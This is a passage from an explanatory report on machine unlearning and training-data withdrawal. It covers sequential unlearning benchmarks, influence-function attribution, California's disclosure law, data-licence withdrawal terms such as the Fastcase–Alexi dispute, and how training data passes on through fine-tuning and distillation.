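The novelist might be happy with that result, since the chatbot would stop reciting her chapters. But the edit seems to have made the models worse at reciting in general, which is different from removing the influence of 50 particular works. A user who asked for a public-domain poem would also get a worse recitation.

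### Hundreds of requests

*SoK* (2025), a survey, illustrates the problem of repeated requests with a hypothetical model that loses 3% of its usefulness with each edit. After twenty edits, it would retain 0.97^20, or 54%. The true rate varies enormously by method. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts, then processed 300 withdrawals one after another. Earlier studies had usually processed fewer than ten. The table gives the results after the last request. Its final column shows how closely the edited model's scores on the withdrawn data match those of a reference model never trained on it, where 1 is a perfect match.

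| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Match on withdrawn data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.0 | 58.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 62.2 | 47.1 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 0.12 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions | 61.2 | 53.0 | 0.59 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 0.73 |

Plain gradient ascent destroyed the model, which then did no better on the multiple-choice knowledge test than guessing, which scores about 25. FIT, the new method, skips text that repeats earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher edit for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. It kept nearly all the model's ability, but its match with the reference fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300, when its scores on the withdrawn data were about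 27% off from the reference.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that a series of edits does more damage than the same edits made separately, partly because similar requests make the model unlearn the same material twice. The paper's remedy kept a match of only 0.60 in the FIT experiment. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports that this remedy and another earlier one fail to maintain both forgetting and usefulness as requests accumulate.

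A developer could instead return to the original model each time and unlearn everything withdrawn so far in one edit, as *SoK* suggests. But it would have to keep the original model and all the withdrawn data, even though people asked it to delete that data. If it deletes the data after each edit, it can't easily check whether a later edit has brought the content back.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

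Better methods might resolve some of these difficulties. Bogen and colleagues argue that others will remain, because people expect one technique both to remove data and to prevent outputs, and achieving either doesn't guarantee the other.

Even after a person's data is removed, a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. In one example, a developer retrains a model without one person's records. The model has still learned from many similar people, so when a user types in that person's age and address, it may correctly infer an illness. Perfect unlearning doesn't prevent this. If the person objected only to the use of her data without consent, the inference may not matter, because the model drew it from other people's data. If she wanted to keep her illness secret, removing her records has not helped much.

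Bogen and colleagues still see a use for unlearning. They expect that some laws will require only reasonable efforts, and that a regulator might not seek a huge fine from a company that removed the data it could find and suppressed most related output. How much effort counts as reasonable depends on the law, and a law that demands actual removal probably won't accept suppression. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025), a position paper, lists several duties under the EU's AI Act that unlearning could help a company meet, but finds critical gaps between what many of them require and what current methods can do.

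An imperfect edit is easiest to justify as a temporary measure. James Zou, the Stanford professor whose UK Biobank model faced withdrawals, proposed this with his student Zach Izzo. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to the Data-Deletion Conundrum* (2021), Izzo describes approximate deletion as a way to remove most traces of a person immediately and retrain "at a later, more opportune time". Under the earlier assumptions, people wait an average of nineteen months until the last model trained on their data is gone. An edit that stops a model from outputting a phone number during those months is worth a few thousand dollars, even if a determined expert could undo it. It is worth much less if the developer keeps building new versions on the same base model and never retrains.

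### What companies promise musicians

*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that some AI companies use unlearning to encourage hesitant musicians to hand over their music, telling them it can always be taken out later. Chris Castle, who campaigns on music policy, calls this practically fiction. He warns that a promise to leave works out of future training doesn't show that an existing model no longer retains what it learned from them. The article doesn't name any company that promised later removal, so it's hard to know how common the promise is or how companies word it.

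For a model trained in the ordinary way, the evidence supports Castle. Unlearning research is at an earlier stage for music than for text. *No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first work to apply unlearning to music generation, and it reports only preliminary results from trying existing methods on one text-to-music model. Those results don't justify telling a musician that a company can cleanly remove an album on request.

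Houghton goes too far in treating removal as impossible until someone invents true unlearning. A company that trained a separate module on each label's catalogue could delete one, and any company can retrain. Suno says it retrained for v6, though retraining costs far more than editing. A musician who hears that a company can remove her songs should ask whether it means retraining, deleting a module, editing the weights or adding a filter. If it means editing, she should also ask whether the company tested the edited model after compression, further training and many other people's requests.

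## Tracing what a piece of data contributed

A musician who asks a company to remove her songs may not know whether the company ever used them, and the company may not know either. Asking whether a model "used" a work combines three questions that people usually don't separate: whether the work was in the training corpus, whether a given output resembles it, and whether training on it changed the model.

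Whether a work is in the training corpus, how much it affected the model, and whether an output matches it are separate questions. A novelist's book might be in the corpus and have had almost no effect on the model. A chatbot might write a sentence that matches one of hers because a reviewer quoted it, or it might have picked up her invented dialect without repeating any of her sentences.

| Question | Tools | What they leave open |
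|---|---|---|
| Was the data in the corpus? | Provenance records, searches of the stored corpus | Whether it had any effect |
| Does an output resemble it? | Text matching, such as OLMoTrace | Whether the output came from that document |
| Did it change the model? | Retraining without it, or estimates such as influence functions and TRAK | How far to trust an estimate that nobody has checked by retraining |

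### Searching the corpus

Provenance records list where each file came from, when and on what terms the developer got it, and which training runs included it. A developer that kept these records can find out in minutes whether withdrawn data was used in training. Otherwise, it has to search the corpus, if it still has a copy.

Such a search can be very fast. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Ai2 that compares a chatbot's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. From each point in the answer, the system finds the longest run of words that appears verbatim in the corpus. It keeps the longest and rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves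 up to ten documents for each. An answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average, on one machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no AI chips.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the model's output. In one of their examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system displays ten documents containing the same words. The model might well have written the sentence without any one of them.

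Exact matching also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked.

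### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether a record changed a model is to retrain without it and compare. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training record z and a query q, such as a prompt together with the model's answer, the score is

score(z, q) = ∇ℓ(q; w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w)

The last two terms are nearly the same calculation as in an influence-based edit. The record's slope ∇ℓ(z; w), in effect divided by the curvature H of the training error, estimates how far the weights w would move if the developer retrained without the record. The first term, ∇ℓ(q; w), gives how such a move affects the query, and ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means the record helped the model produce the answer, because removing it should raise the error.

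The earlier example of ten numbers with an average of 5 shows how accurate the formula is. Removing the number 14 lowers the average to 4. If the query is the number 6 and the error is half the squared distance from the average, the removal raises the error from 0.5 to 2, an increase of 1.5. In the formula, the slopes are 5 − 6 = −1 for the query and 5 − 14 = −9 for the record, and the curvature from all ten numbers is 10. The score is (−1) × (−9) ÷ 10 = 0.9, which has the right sign but is 40% too low. The formula is exact only for a tiny reduction in a record's weight, and it extrapolates in a straight line from there to complete removal.

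Language models add other sources of error. The formula assumes a bowl-shaped error curve, as the certificates for edited models do, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that language models rarely fit this assumption. With the usual mathematical fixes, the score no longer estimates the effect of leaving a record out.

Random variation between training runs also makes a single example's contribution hard to measure. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment with a small network in which this variation hid the effect of removing one example. The effect became visible only in averages over a very large number of runs, and no developer could train a frontier model that many times.

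Practical methods also have to replace H with something smaller. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from much smaller tables. TRAK uses random projections to compress each record's slope into a much shorter list of numbers, which makes the curvature manageable. *TRAK* (2023) tested the method on the language model mT5. The researchers fine-tuned mT5 on a set of abstracts, picked out facts that the model got right only after this training, and checked whether TRAK could find the abstracts that stated them.

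### How well the estimates match retraining

In the largest recent demonstration, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stored compressed gradients for 3.8 million of the examples used to fine-tune Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights. Depending on the compression, the index took up 334 to 1,335 gigabytes, and scoring 1,000 queries against it took about 4 to 14 minutes.

Retraining Apertus to check these scores was impractical, so Li and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured whether the answer became more likely. They compared their scores with real retraining only on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. When they retrained it on different parts of its training set, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. EK-FAC reached 0.39 but took 20 hours to answer the same queries,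 while their method took less than five minutes. In a smaller test, where they removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated the training 50 times, the correlation was 0.40.

These figures are too low to settle a dispute about one record, and it's unclear whether they would be better or worse for a model hundreds of times larger. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several recent studies of language models found only a weak match between influence scores and the effects of actually removing or reweighting data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls full retraining checks prohibitive even for Pythia, a family of fairly small research models.

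Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated certain facts. Where the retrained model had lost a pattern or fact, they tested whether the scores identified the removed sentences. For one easy pattern ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of the kind removed. For facts, the share was at most 35%. With the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. The project took about 1,700 chip-hours.

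Tracing doesn't clearly work better on larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, where a document supporting the fact was among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Some of this weakness may be fixable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They noticed that the usual error measure gives a weak signal for the facts a model knows best. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, that token's slope contains the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99, only a hundredth of the signal remains. If a model has learned a phone number thoroughly, attribution may therefore show almost no influence from the document that contained it.

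Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of true sources recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The first change also helped in a test with real retraining on an older benchmark. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 8% before the correction and by 40% after it. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the reduction from 30% to 46%. Even so, plain keyword search did very well on their invented facts, which gave it distinctive names to match.

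Cost is the other obstacle. Computing a record's slope takes about as many operations as training on it once. Doing this for every page in the corpus of the earlier $190 million model would cost roughly another $190 million, and the developer could retrain without the novel for that amount. Storage would cost less. At the smallest index size per example in Li and colleagues' Apertus test, 42 billion pages would need about 4 petabytes, which would cost just under $1 million a year. A developer would more likely use text search to pick out a million candidate pages and compute slopes only for those, which would cost about $4,600. But this shortcut misses sources that share few words with the output, because text search can't find them.

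### Two copies of one document

Suppose two web pages, A and B, contain the same sentence with a woman's phone number, and the model can learn the number from either page alone.

| Pages in the corpus | Chance that the model gives the correct number |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| A only | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| Neither | 1% |

Removing page A or page B alone doesn't change the chance, but removing both lowers it by 89 percentage points. Adding up the results of separate tests would therefore give a combined effect of zero. In a real model, the separate effects would probably be small rather than exactly zero.

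Standard influence scores rate a group of examples by adding up its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain that this underestimates the effect of removing a group of similar examples. They add a term for each pair that is large when both examples push the model the same way. In all six tests, which used small models and deliberately similar groups, the new score correlated better with the results of actual retraining than the standard score did, by up to 0.67.

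Repetition also makes sources harder to find. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50, the share that standard TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%. A low score is therefore least informative for popular works, which exist in many copies.

A developer who says that one person's data made no difference may be right in the narrow sense that the model would behave the same without it. But the model may still have learned the data. If the novelist's publisher withdraws its file and two pirated copies remain, a test that removes only that file will show no effect, because the model can learn the same text from the copies. The developer could also truthfully tell each of a million users that their conversations made no difference, even if the model would be much worse if all of those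 conversations were removed.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia model without the sentences supporting facts it had learned, its accuracy on 3,221 facts fell by only 3.2 points. The model had lost 261 facts, but it now got others right by chance on the multiple-choice test, which kept the average from falling further. A claim of "no difference" means little unless the developer removes every copy it can find at once and tests the outputs that the person is worried about.

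### Cheaper withdrawals and better evidence

Good tracing would make withdrawals cheaper. Text search and attribution could together find more of the forget set than either does alone, because attribution may find a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Provenance records show which models need rebuilding. If a developer has four base models that cost $190 million each, and its records prove that only one trained on the withdrawn archive, it avoids spending $570 million to retrain the other three.

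The same records can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A court can order a developer to hand over a list of the files in each training run, or scores that rank a plaintiff's articles among the main influences on a model's answer. Without these records, the plaintiff may have to prove use by extracting memorized text. A developer might therefore keep only the provenance records it needs for its own work and avoid running attribution on disputed sources. That would be rational for the company, but it would make it harder for others to find out what data it used.

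Attribution could also help to price a source, but the two web pages show that the price depends heavily on the method. If payment depends on what happens when one page is removed, both owners get nothing. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead averages what each page adds over every order in which the developer could add them. Each page adds 89 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each is credited with 44.5. Calculating this exactly for ten sources takes 1,024 models, one for each combination. Training that many frontier models is impractical, but a modular design such as FlexOlmo could switch its seven added sources on and off in all 128 combinations without retraining.

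Music companies are already writing attribution into licences. In September 2025, the Swedish collecting society STIM introduced a licence that requires AI music services to use outside technology, supplied by the company Sureel, to trace generated songs back to the works that influenced them. Such a licence needs a rule for duplicates, since a studio recording and a live version of the same song could each be judged worthless because the other is present. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified influences could lead to unfair compensation, and their results for facts suggest that such errors would be common with the text methods they tested.

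### When losing a source hurts the model

How much withdrawing a source harms a model depends on whether other data can replace it. Gearspace, a forum for audio engineers, holds decades of technical discussion, much of which may exist nowhere else. A model trained without it could be noticeably worse at helping someone mix a record, and general benchmarks would not show the difference. Any one newspaper is easier to replace, because other outlets cover most of the same events.

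Sources also differ in how likely they are to leave. Universities, government agencies and volunteer projects have their own reasons to publish openly, and most will continue whether or not AI developers pay them. A large newspaper that blocks crawlers may be bargaining for a better price. Small sites that depend on advertising are in a weaker position. They lose visitors when chatbots answer the questions that used to bring people in, so it may make sense for them to block crawlers or shut down. A developer would often gain by paying such a site to stay open, but negotiating with thousands of them could cost more than most are worth. A standard licence with a default price, which owners could refuse, might solve this.

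This is an economic argument, and nobody has yet measured how much such departures damage a frontier model. Attribution could supply some of the evidence. Until it does, a developer deserves some suspicion if it warns that losing a source would do serious harm but tells the owner that the source contributed almost nothing.

### The duty to keep records

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law doesn't expressly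 require a searchable list of works, and OpenAI's summary names broad groups such as public material, partners' data and information from users. An illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset to check, but not whether it contains her drawings.

Elon Musk's xAI is challenging California's disclosure law. It argues that the law is too vague, forces the company to speak, and takes its property unconstitutionally by making it reveal trade secrets. It says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answers that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. On November 18, the company asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal. Popular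 AI reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28 and that the duty to disclose remains in force.

As proposed in 2025, a second California bill, AB 412, would require developers to document each copyrighted work they knew they had trained on and to answer owners who asked about theirs. It passed the state assembly that year and then stalled in the senate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the required information often does not exist. Copyright arises automatically, no register lists every work and its owner, and most web pages carry no reliable record of who holds the rights. The EFF also feared that only the largest companies could afford to comply.

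Supporters, including performers' and artists' groups, answered that owners can't license or defend their work if only the developer knows what it used. They also pointed out that the bill required developers to document only what they knew about.

A developer can answer an owner who sends in the text of her book by searching the corpus for that text. OLMoTrace does this across trillions of tokens in seconds. The developer doesn't need a complete list of owners, which the EFF rightly says nobody could compile for a corpus of 3 billion documents. The search would miss paraphrases and badly scanned copies, and images and music need other matching methods. It would also be little help to a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model and has no corpus to search.

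## Withdrawal rights written into data licences

An owner who licenses data to a developer can settle in the contract what happens when the licence ends, while an owner whose work was collected by a crawler has to rely on a statute, a lawsuit or the developer's goodwill. Companies rarely publish these contracts, so most of the known terms come from templates, lawsuits and press reports. They show what parties can agree on but are poor evidence of what most contracts contain.

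### What the contract can require

| Term | What the developer has to do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new training | Leave the data out of later training runs | Every model already trained |
| Delete stored copies | Erase the files | Whatever the weights learned |
| Retire existing models | Stop offering them by a set date | Copies that others downloaded |
| Limit successor models | Build nothing new from the old weights or their output | Successors finished before the licence ended, unless the contract covers them |
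| Certify deletion | Sign a statement that the deletion is complete | Copies the signer didn't know about |
| Allow audits | Show the owner its training logs | Anything the logs omit |
| Allocate the cost | Pay for the kinds of removal assigned to it | Disputes over which kind a request needs |

A contract can require a developer to delete training data but let it keep the model trained on that data. Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, a template for open-source projects, requires the developer to delete the training data when the agreement ends, except for any it must keep by law. The developer keeps irrevocable rights in the trained model, with no limits on how it uses the model, and the data provider gets no claim on later models built from it.

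Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. If a hospital supplies scans under this template and later ends the agreement, the developer deletes the scans but must keep the model trained on them available to the public for another year, or longer if the developer is still using it.

Other licences leave more room for argument. A dataset licence from the software company Nuix (2025) requires a licensee, on termination, to "cease all use of the Dataset and destroy all copies". A developer could argue that running a finished model doesn't use the dataset, and the licensor could answer that a model able to recite the data contains a copy of it. Some of the dataset files may also survive, since contracts often exempt backups. For example, the *Data License Agreement* of Defined.ai, which sells training data, lets a party keep backup copies of confidential information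 if it keeps them confidential.

The parties to a data licence can have very different assumptions about removal. Terms.Law's *Licensing archive imagery into a model training set*, a lawyer's account of one deal with identifying details changed, describes an archive licensing about a million images to a developer. The archive assumed that the developer would retrain the model, or reduce the images' weight in it, whenever a photographer withdrew. The developer assumed it would never have to remove anything after signing.

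The archive and the developer agreed on three levels of removal: de-identification, "weighted suppression" and full retraining. Who paid depended on the level. The archive could also audit the logged training inputs periodically. When a removal request arrived, the developer de-identified the data and did not have to retrain the model.

### HarperCollins and the three-year licence

In November 2024, HarperCollins became the first of the five biggest trade publishers to license books for AI training. Publishers Weekly reported that the deal covered selected older nonfiction for three years, at $5,000 a title, split equally between publisher and author. Authors had to opt in. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but an anonymous source told Bloomberg it was Microsoft. The buyer also agreed to limit verbatim reproduction and not to train on pirated content. The second promise would help an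 author who later wants every copy of her book removed.

Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said it was unclear what would happen after the three-year term, since nobody can untrain an AI. HarperCollins did not answer him publicly.

*HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company* (2024), an AFP report published by Fortune, describes an offer letter proposing payment for training a model for up to three years. The three years could limit how long the buyer may train on the books, how long it may store them, or how long it may offer the resulting models. The reported terms best fit a limit on training. If so, the buyer could train a model on the last day and sell it for years, and the time limit would mainly give authors a chance to be paid again for later models.

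It would not have been absurd to ask the developer to retire the models at the end of the term. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus in general service for 22 months, so a model released early in a three-year licence would probably be retired before the licence expired. Models trained late in the term might still be in service when it ended, but the developer could leave the books out of their training data.

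Many licences are about as short as this one. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, based on one newsletter writer's record of 44 deals, lists terms ranging from two years (Associated Press with OpenAI) to six (Shutterstock with OpenAI). Reddit's 2024 stock-market filing reported data licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. The academic publisher Wiley instead sold access to older books for a single payment of $23 million.

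Some newer deals avoid the question of what happens to the model when the licence ends. The Washington Post described summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT when it announced its agreement with OpenAI, and did not mention training. If the articles are only in a searchable database, the developer can stop using them on the day the licence expires.

### Fastcase and Alexi

Older licences can be unclear about whether they allow training. In December 2021, the American legal publisher Fastcase licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi, a Toronto company that sold legal research memos. The law firm Proskauer (2025) notes that this was well before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known. The licence was perpetual but allowed use only for "internal research purposes", and it prohibited commercial use and any use that competed with Fastcase.

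Alexi's lawyers originally reviewed every memo, but by late 2024 they no longer did, and customers put questions directly to a chat program. Fastcase sent Alexi a notice of breach in October 2025 and sued a month later. Fastcase's *Complaint* (2025) quotes a letter in which Alexi's lawyer acknowledged that Alexi had used the database as training data and called this "exactly what Alexi was paying Fastcase nearly a quarter million dollars for annually."

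Fastcase argues that research directed by customers is not internal, and that Alexi now competes with Fastcase and shows customers the full text of its cases. Alexi answers that only its own software searches the database. It also argues that Fastcase always knew Alexi sold memos, so a ban on every paid use would have made the licence pointless. Alexi adds in its *Memo in Support of TRO* (2025) that its use matches how the two companies had dealt with each other for four years.

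Alexi seems to have the better argument about paid use. Fastcase looks stronger on the full-text cases, because the licence also prohibited publishing or distributing the data. Alexi, however, says a Fastcase executive gave it permission. Both judgments are tentative because the parties have blacked out much of their filings.

Fastcase wants the court to order Alexi to destroy the data and any "embeddings, model weights" or other material derived from it, and to certify that it has done so. Fastcase's complaint cites no clause in which Alexi promised to give up a model. Fastcase is asking for destruction as a remedy for breach, and a court that found a breach could award money instead.

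Fastcase stopped sending Alexi new cases on December 3, 2025. Later that month, Judge Richard Leon refused to order Fastcase to resume, calling the harm Alexi claimed "primarily economic", according to LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025). Both sides then asked him to decide the contract claims without a trial. The hearing was scheduled for July 8, 2026, according to LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High Stakes Fight* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled on those requests by early December.

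### Withdrawal as an option

A right to withdraw resembles a financial option. The licensor can use it or not, and the developer bears most of the cost if it does. The developer should therefore pay less for a licence that includes this right. Let V be what the data is worth to the developer, q the chance that the licensor withdraws, R the cost of complying, and B the remaining benefit that the developer would lose. Then

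highest price worth paying = V − q × (R + B)

Suppose a newspaper archive is worth $20 million to a developer, who would lose $8 million of that value if the data were withdrawn. If withdrawal also forces an immediate rebuild of the earlier $190 million model, the total loss is $198 million. A 5% chance of withdrawal then lowers the most the developer should pay to 20 − 0.05 × 198 = $10.1 million. If the chance exceeds about 10%, the developer should refuse the archive even if it is free.

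The contract could instead require twelve months' notice. On the earlier schedule of a freeze every six months and a release four months later, the developer would release a model trained without the withdrawn data within ten months of the notice. It would then pay only for retiring old versions early, say $5 million.

Notice helps much less if freezes are 18 months apart and releases take ten months. A clean model arrives within the year only if the notice comes in the last two months before a freeze, which is a one-in-nine chance. The expected cost of removal is 8/9 × $190 million + 1/9 × $5 million, or about $169 million.

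The developer could also put the archive in a removable module, as in FlexOlmo. Under the table's assumptions, this lowers the archive's total value to $17 million and its remaining value to $6.8 million, and deleting the module and testing the model costs $1 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Value of the data | Expected cost of removal | Highest price, 5% chance of withdrawal | Highest price, 25% chance |
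|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent use | 20 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Withdrawal at once, with a rebuild | 20 | 190 | 10.1 | Nothing |
| 12 months' notice, freezes every 6 months | 20 | 5 | 19.4 | 16.8 |
| 12 months' notice, freezes every 18 months | 20 | 169 | 11.1 | Nothing |
| Removable module | 17 | 1 | 16.6 | 15.1 |

When new base models are frequent, a year's notice reduces the discount from $9.9 million to about $0.6 million. The module is better value when new base models are rare or the licensor insists on immediate withdrawal. A licensor that insists on this gives up almost half the price, which makes sense only if withdrawing early matters a great deal to it.

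A single author is unlikely to obtain a withdrawal right that requires the developer to rebuild the model. At a licence fee of $5,000 per title, even a 1-in-38,000 chance of a $190 million rebuild has an expected cost equal to the whole fee. Authors have a better chance as a group, because one rebuild can cover several withdrawals. If 20 licensors each have an independent 5% chance of withdrawing on the same permitted date, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The expected rebuilding cost is then $122 million, compared with $190 million if each withdrawal needed its own rebuild.

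Legal publishers have priced permanent and renewable rights separately. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that in 2017 the start-up ROSS Intelligence paid $900,000 for perpetual use of a case-law database and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. The permanent right cost as much as 18 years of updates, but this is a loose comparison because the archive held far more cases than a year of new decisions.

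ROSS closed its service in January 2021 and asked in June 2026 to restart the updates. Clio, the legal software company that now owns the data, sued in October for a ruling that it doesn't have to supply them. Clio does not contest any rights ROSS still has in the cases ROSS received before closing.

### The hold-up problem

Before training, the owner of the $20 million archive can't charge more than $20 million, because the developer would do without it. After training, an owner with the right to stop the model immediately could demand $100 million, and paying would still be cheaper than a $190 million rebuild. Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party makes an investment it can't recover, and the other threatens to end the relationship unless it gets a larger share.

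The owner's demand depends on the cost of removing the archive, so the owner would have the same leverage even if the archive made no measurable difference to the model. A developer that foresees this may refuse the licence, even when both sides would have gained from it.

A licensor's threat to withdraw its data weakens as the developer gets closer to releasing a model trained without that data, so the licensor has a reason to give notice just after the developer has finalized a training corpus. Long notice periods reduce that advantage. The parties can also agree at the start on a price, say $3 million, that the developer may pay to keep its existing models after a withdrawal.

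A period for correcting breaches helps the developer less. Microsoft's template and the Fastcase licence both allow 30 days, but the $190 million training run takes 58 days on 50,000 chips. A developer that trained outside the terms of its licence would have time to delete the files but not to train a replacement model.

Alexi accuses Fastcase of using a breach claim as leverage to make it give up a contract option. Alexi says the option allowed any future buyer of Alexi to purchase Fastcase's whole archive of older cases, which became a problem when Clio agreed to buy Fastcase's parent company, vLex, for about $1 billion. According to Alexi, Fastcase's founder asked it to give up the option for nothing and warned of "trouble", and the breach notice arrived days later. Fastcase and its owners deny that the claim was a pretext and argue that motive is irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract.

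Whoever is right, Alexi would struggle to replace Fastcase's database, which it describes as one of only three comprehensive collections of American case law. Fastcase estimates that digitizing even part of such a collection would cost $5 million to $10 million, at least 20 times what Alexi paid each year. Fastcase could therefore raise its price considerably before it became cheaper for Alexi to build its own.

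A licensor that has granted permanent rights in the model can withhold only new articles or access for retrieval when the licence comes up for renewal, because the developer has already trained the model on the old material. An owner that mainly fears selling too cheaply can protect itself without a right to stop the model's use. For example, the Associated Press reportedly has a clause that lets it reset its deal with OpenAI if another publisher gets better terms.

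### Opt-outs from shared datasets

Some dataset publishers let people withdraw their data even though no contract requires it. The best-known example in software is The Stack, a collection of GitHub source code released in October 2022 by BigCode, a project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The code has permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, but programmers can still look up their usernames and ask BigCode to remove their code.

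BigCode applied opt-out requests made by November 15, 2022 to version 1.1 of the dataset and those made by February 9, 2023 to version 1.2. It trained a small model, SantaCoder, on version 1.1 and released the weights in December 2022. It trained the larger StarCoder on version 1.2 and released it the following May. A programmer who opted out in January 2023 therefore kept her code out of StarCoder but not SantaCoder, which BigCode did not retrain or recall.

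The Stack's terms go further than many opt-outs by requiring anyone who downloads the dataset to replace their copy with the newest usable version, so a removal is supposed to reach other developers' servers too. BigCode has no practical way to check that they comply, and the terms don't require them to retrain models built on an older copy. Code that someone else has pasted into another project can also stay in the dataset, because BigCode removes whole repositories at their owners' request.

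Opt-outs for images have worked in much the same way. In December 2022, Stability AI agreed to honor artists' opt-out requests, collected by the start-up Spawning, when training the third version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Copies of earlier versions that people had already downloaded did not change. Shutterstock lets photographers exclude their pictures from datasets it licenses in future, but this does not recall datasets that developers already have. Adobe trained its Firefly generator on pictures from its image library without letting contributors opt out.

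## Fine-tuned and distilled models that inherit the data

A contract binds the developer that signed it, but by the time someone withdraws data, other people may have built on the developer's model. Suppose a base model was trained on the novel, and since then a hospital has fine-tuned the model on discharge letters, a hobbyist has merged two customized versions of it, and a start-up has trained a small model on its answers. None of them had a copy of the book, and deleting the publisher's file does not change their models.

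### Three paths of inheritance

The hospital's model inherits the most because fine-tuning begins with the base model's weights. Many customers train only a low-rank adapter, which leaves those weights unchanged, so the finished product contains everything the base model stored. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, usually only a little, and may erase some of what the base model had memorized, though only testing can show how much. Either way, the hospital's model depends on the novel, because without it the fine-tuning would have started from different weights.

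Merging doesn't dilute this dependence. Let w₀ be the base weights and δ_A and δ_B the changes that two customers made by fine-tuning. A simple merge averages their models:

½(w₀ + δ_A) + ½(w₀ + δ_B) = w₀ + ½(δ_A + δ_B)

The merge keeps the base weights in full, including whatever the novel contributed to them. If the novel was only in customer A's fine-tuning data, the merge halves the change that the data made to the weights, but the merged model may still be able to reproduce some of the text.

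The start-up used distillation, training its own smaller model (the "student") on text generated by the developer's model (the "teacher") without copying any weights. Any passage of the novel that the teacher generated is now part of the student's training text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher able to reproduce its training data exposes its students to that data.

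It is uncertain how much else passes to the student. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages. They trained a student with 1.4 billion weights to match the teacher's predictions on the same passages, and trained a comparison model of the student's size in the ordinary way. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the comparison model had not, and the student picked up only 18 of them. Students that trained on text the teacher had written, as the start-up's did, inherited 2.7 times as many such passages as students that matched its probabilities.

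These students were trained directly on the passages, so the experiment doesn't show what a student trained only on the teacher's answers would inherit. Borkar and colleagues also cite a machine translation study that found the opposite, with students typically inheriting what their teachers had memorized.

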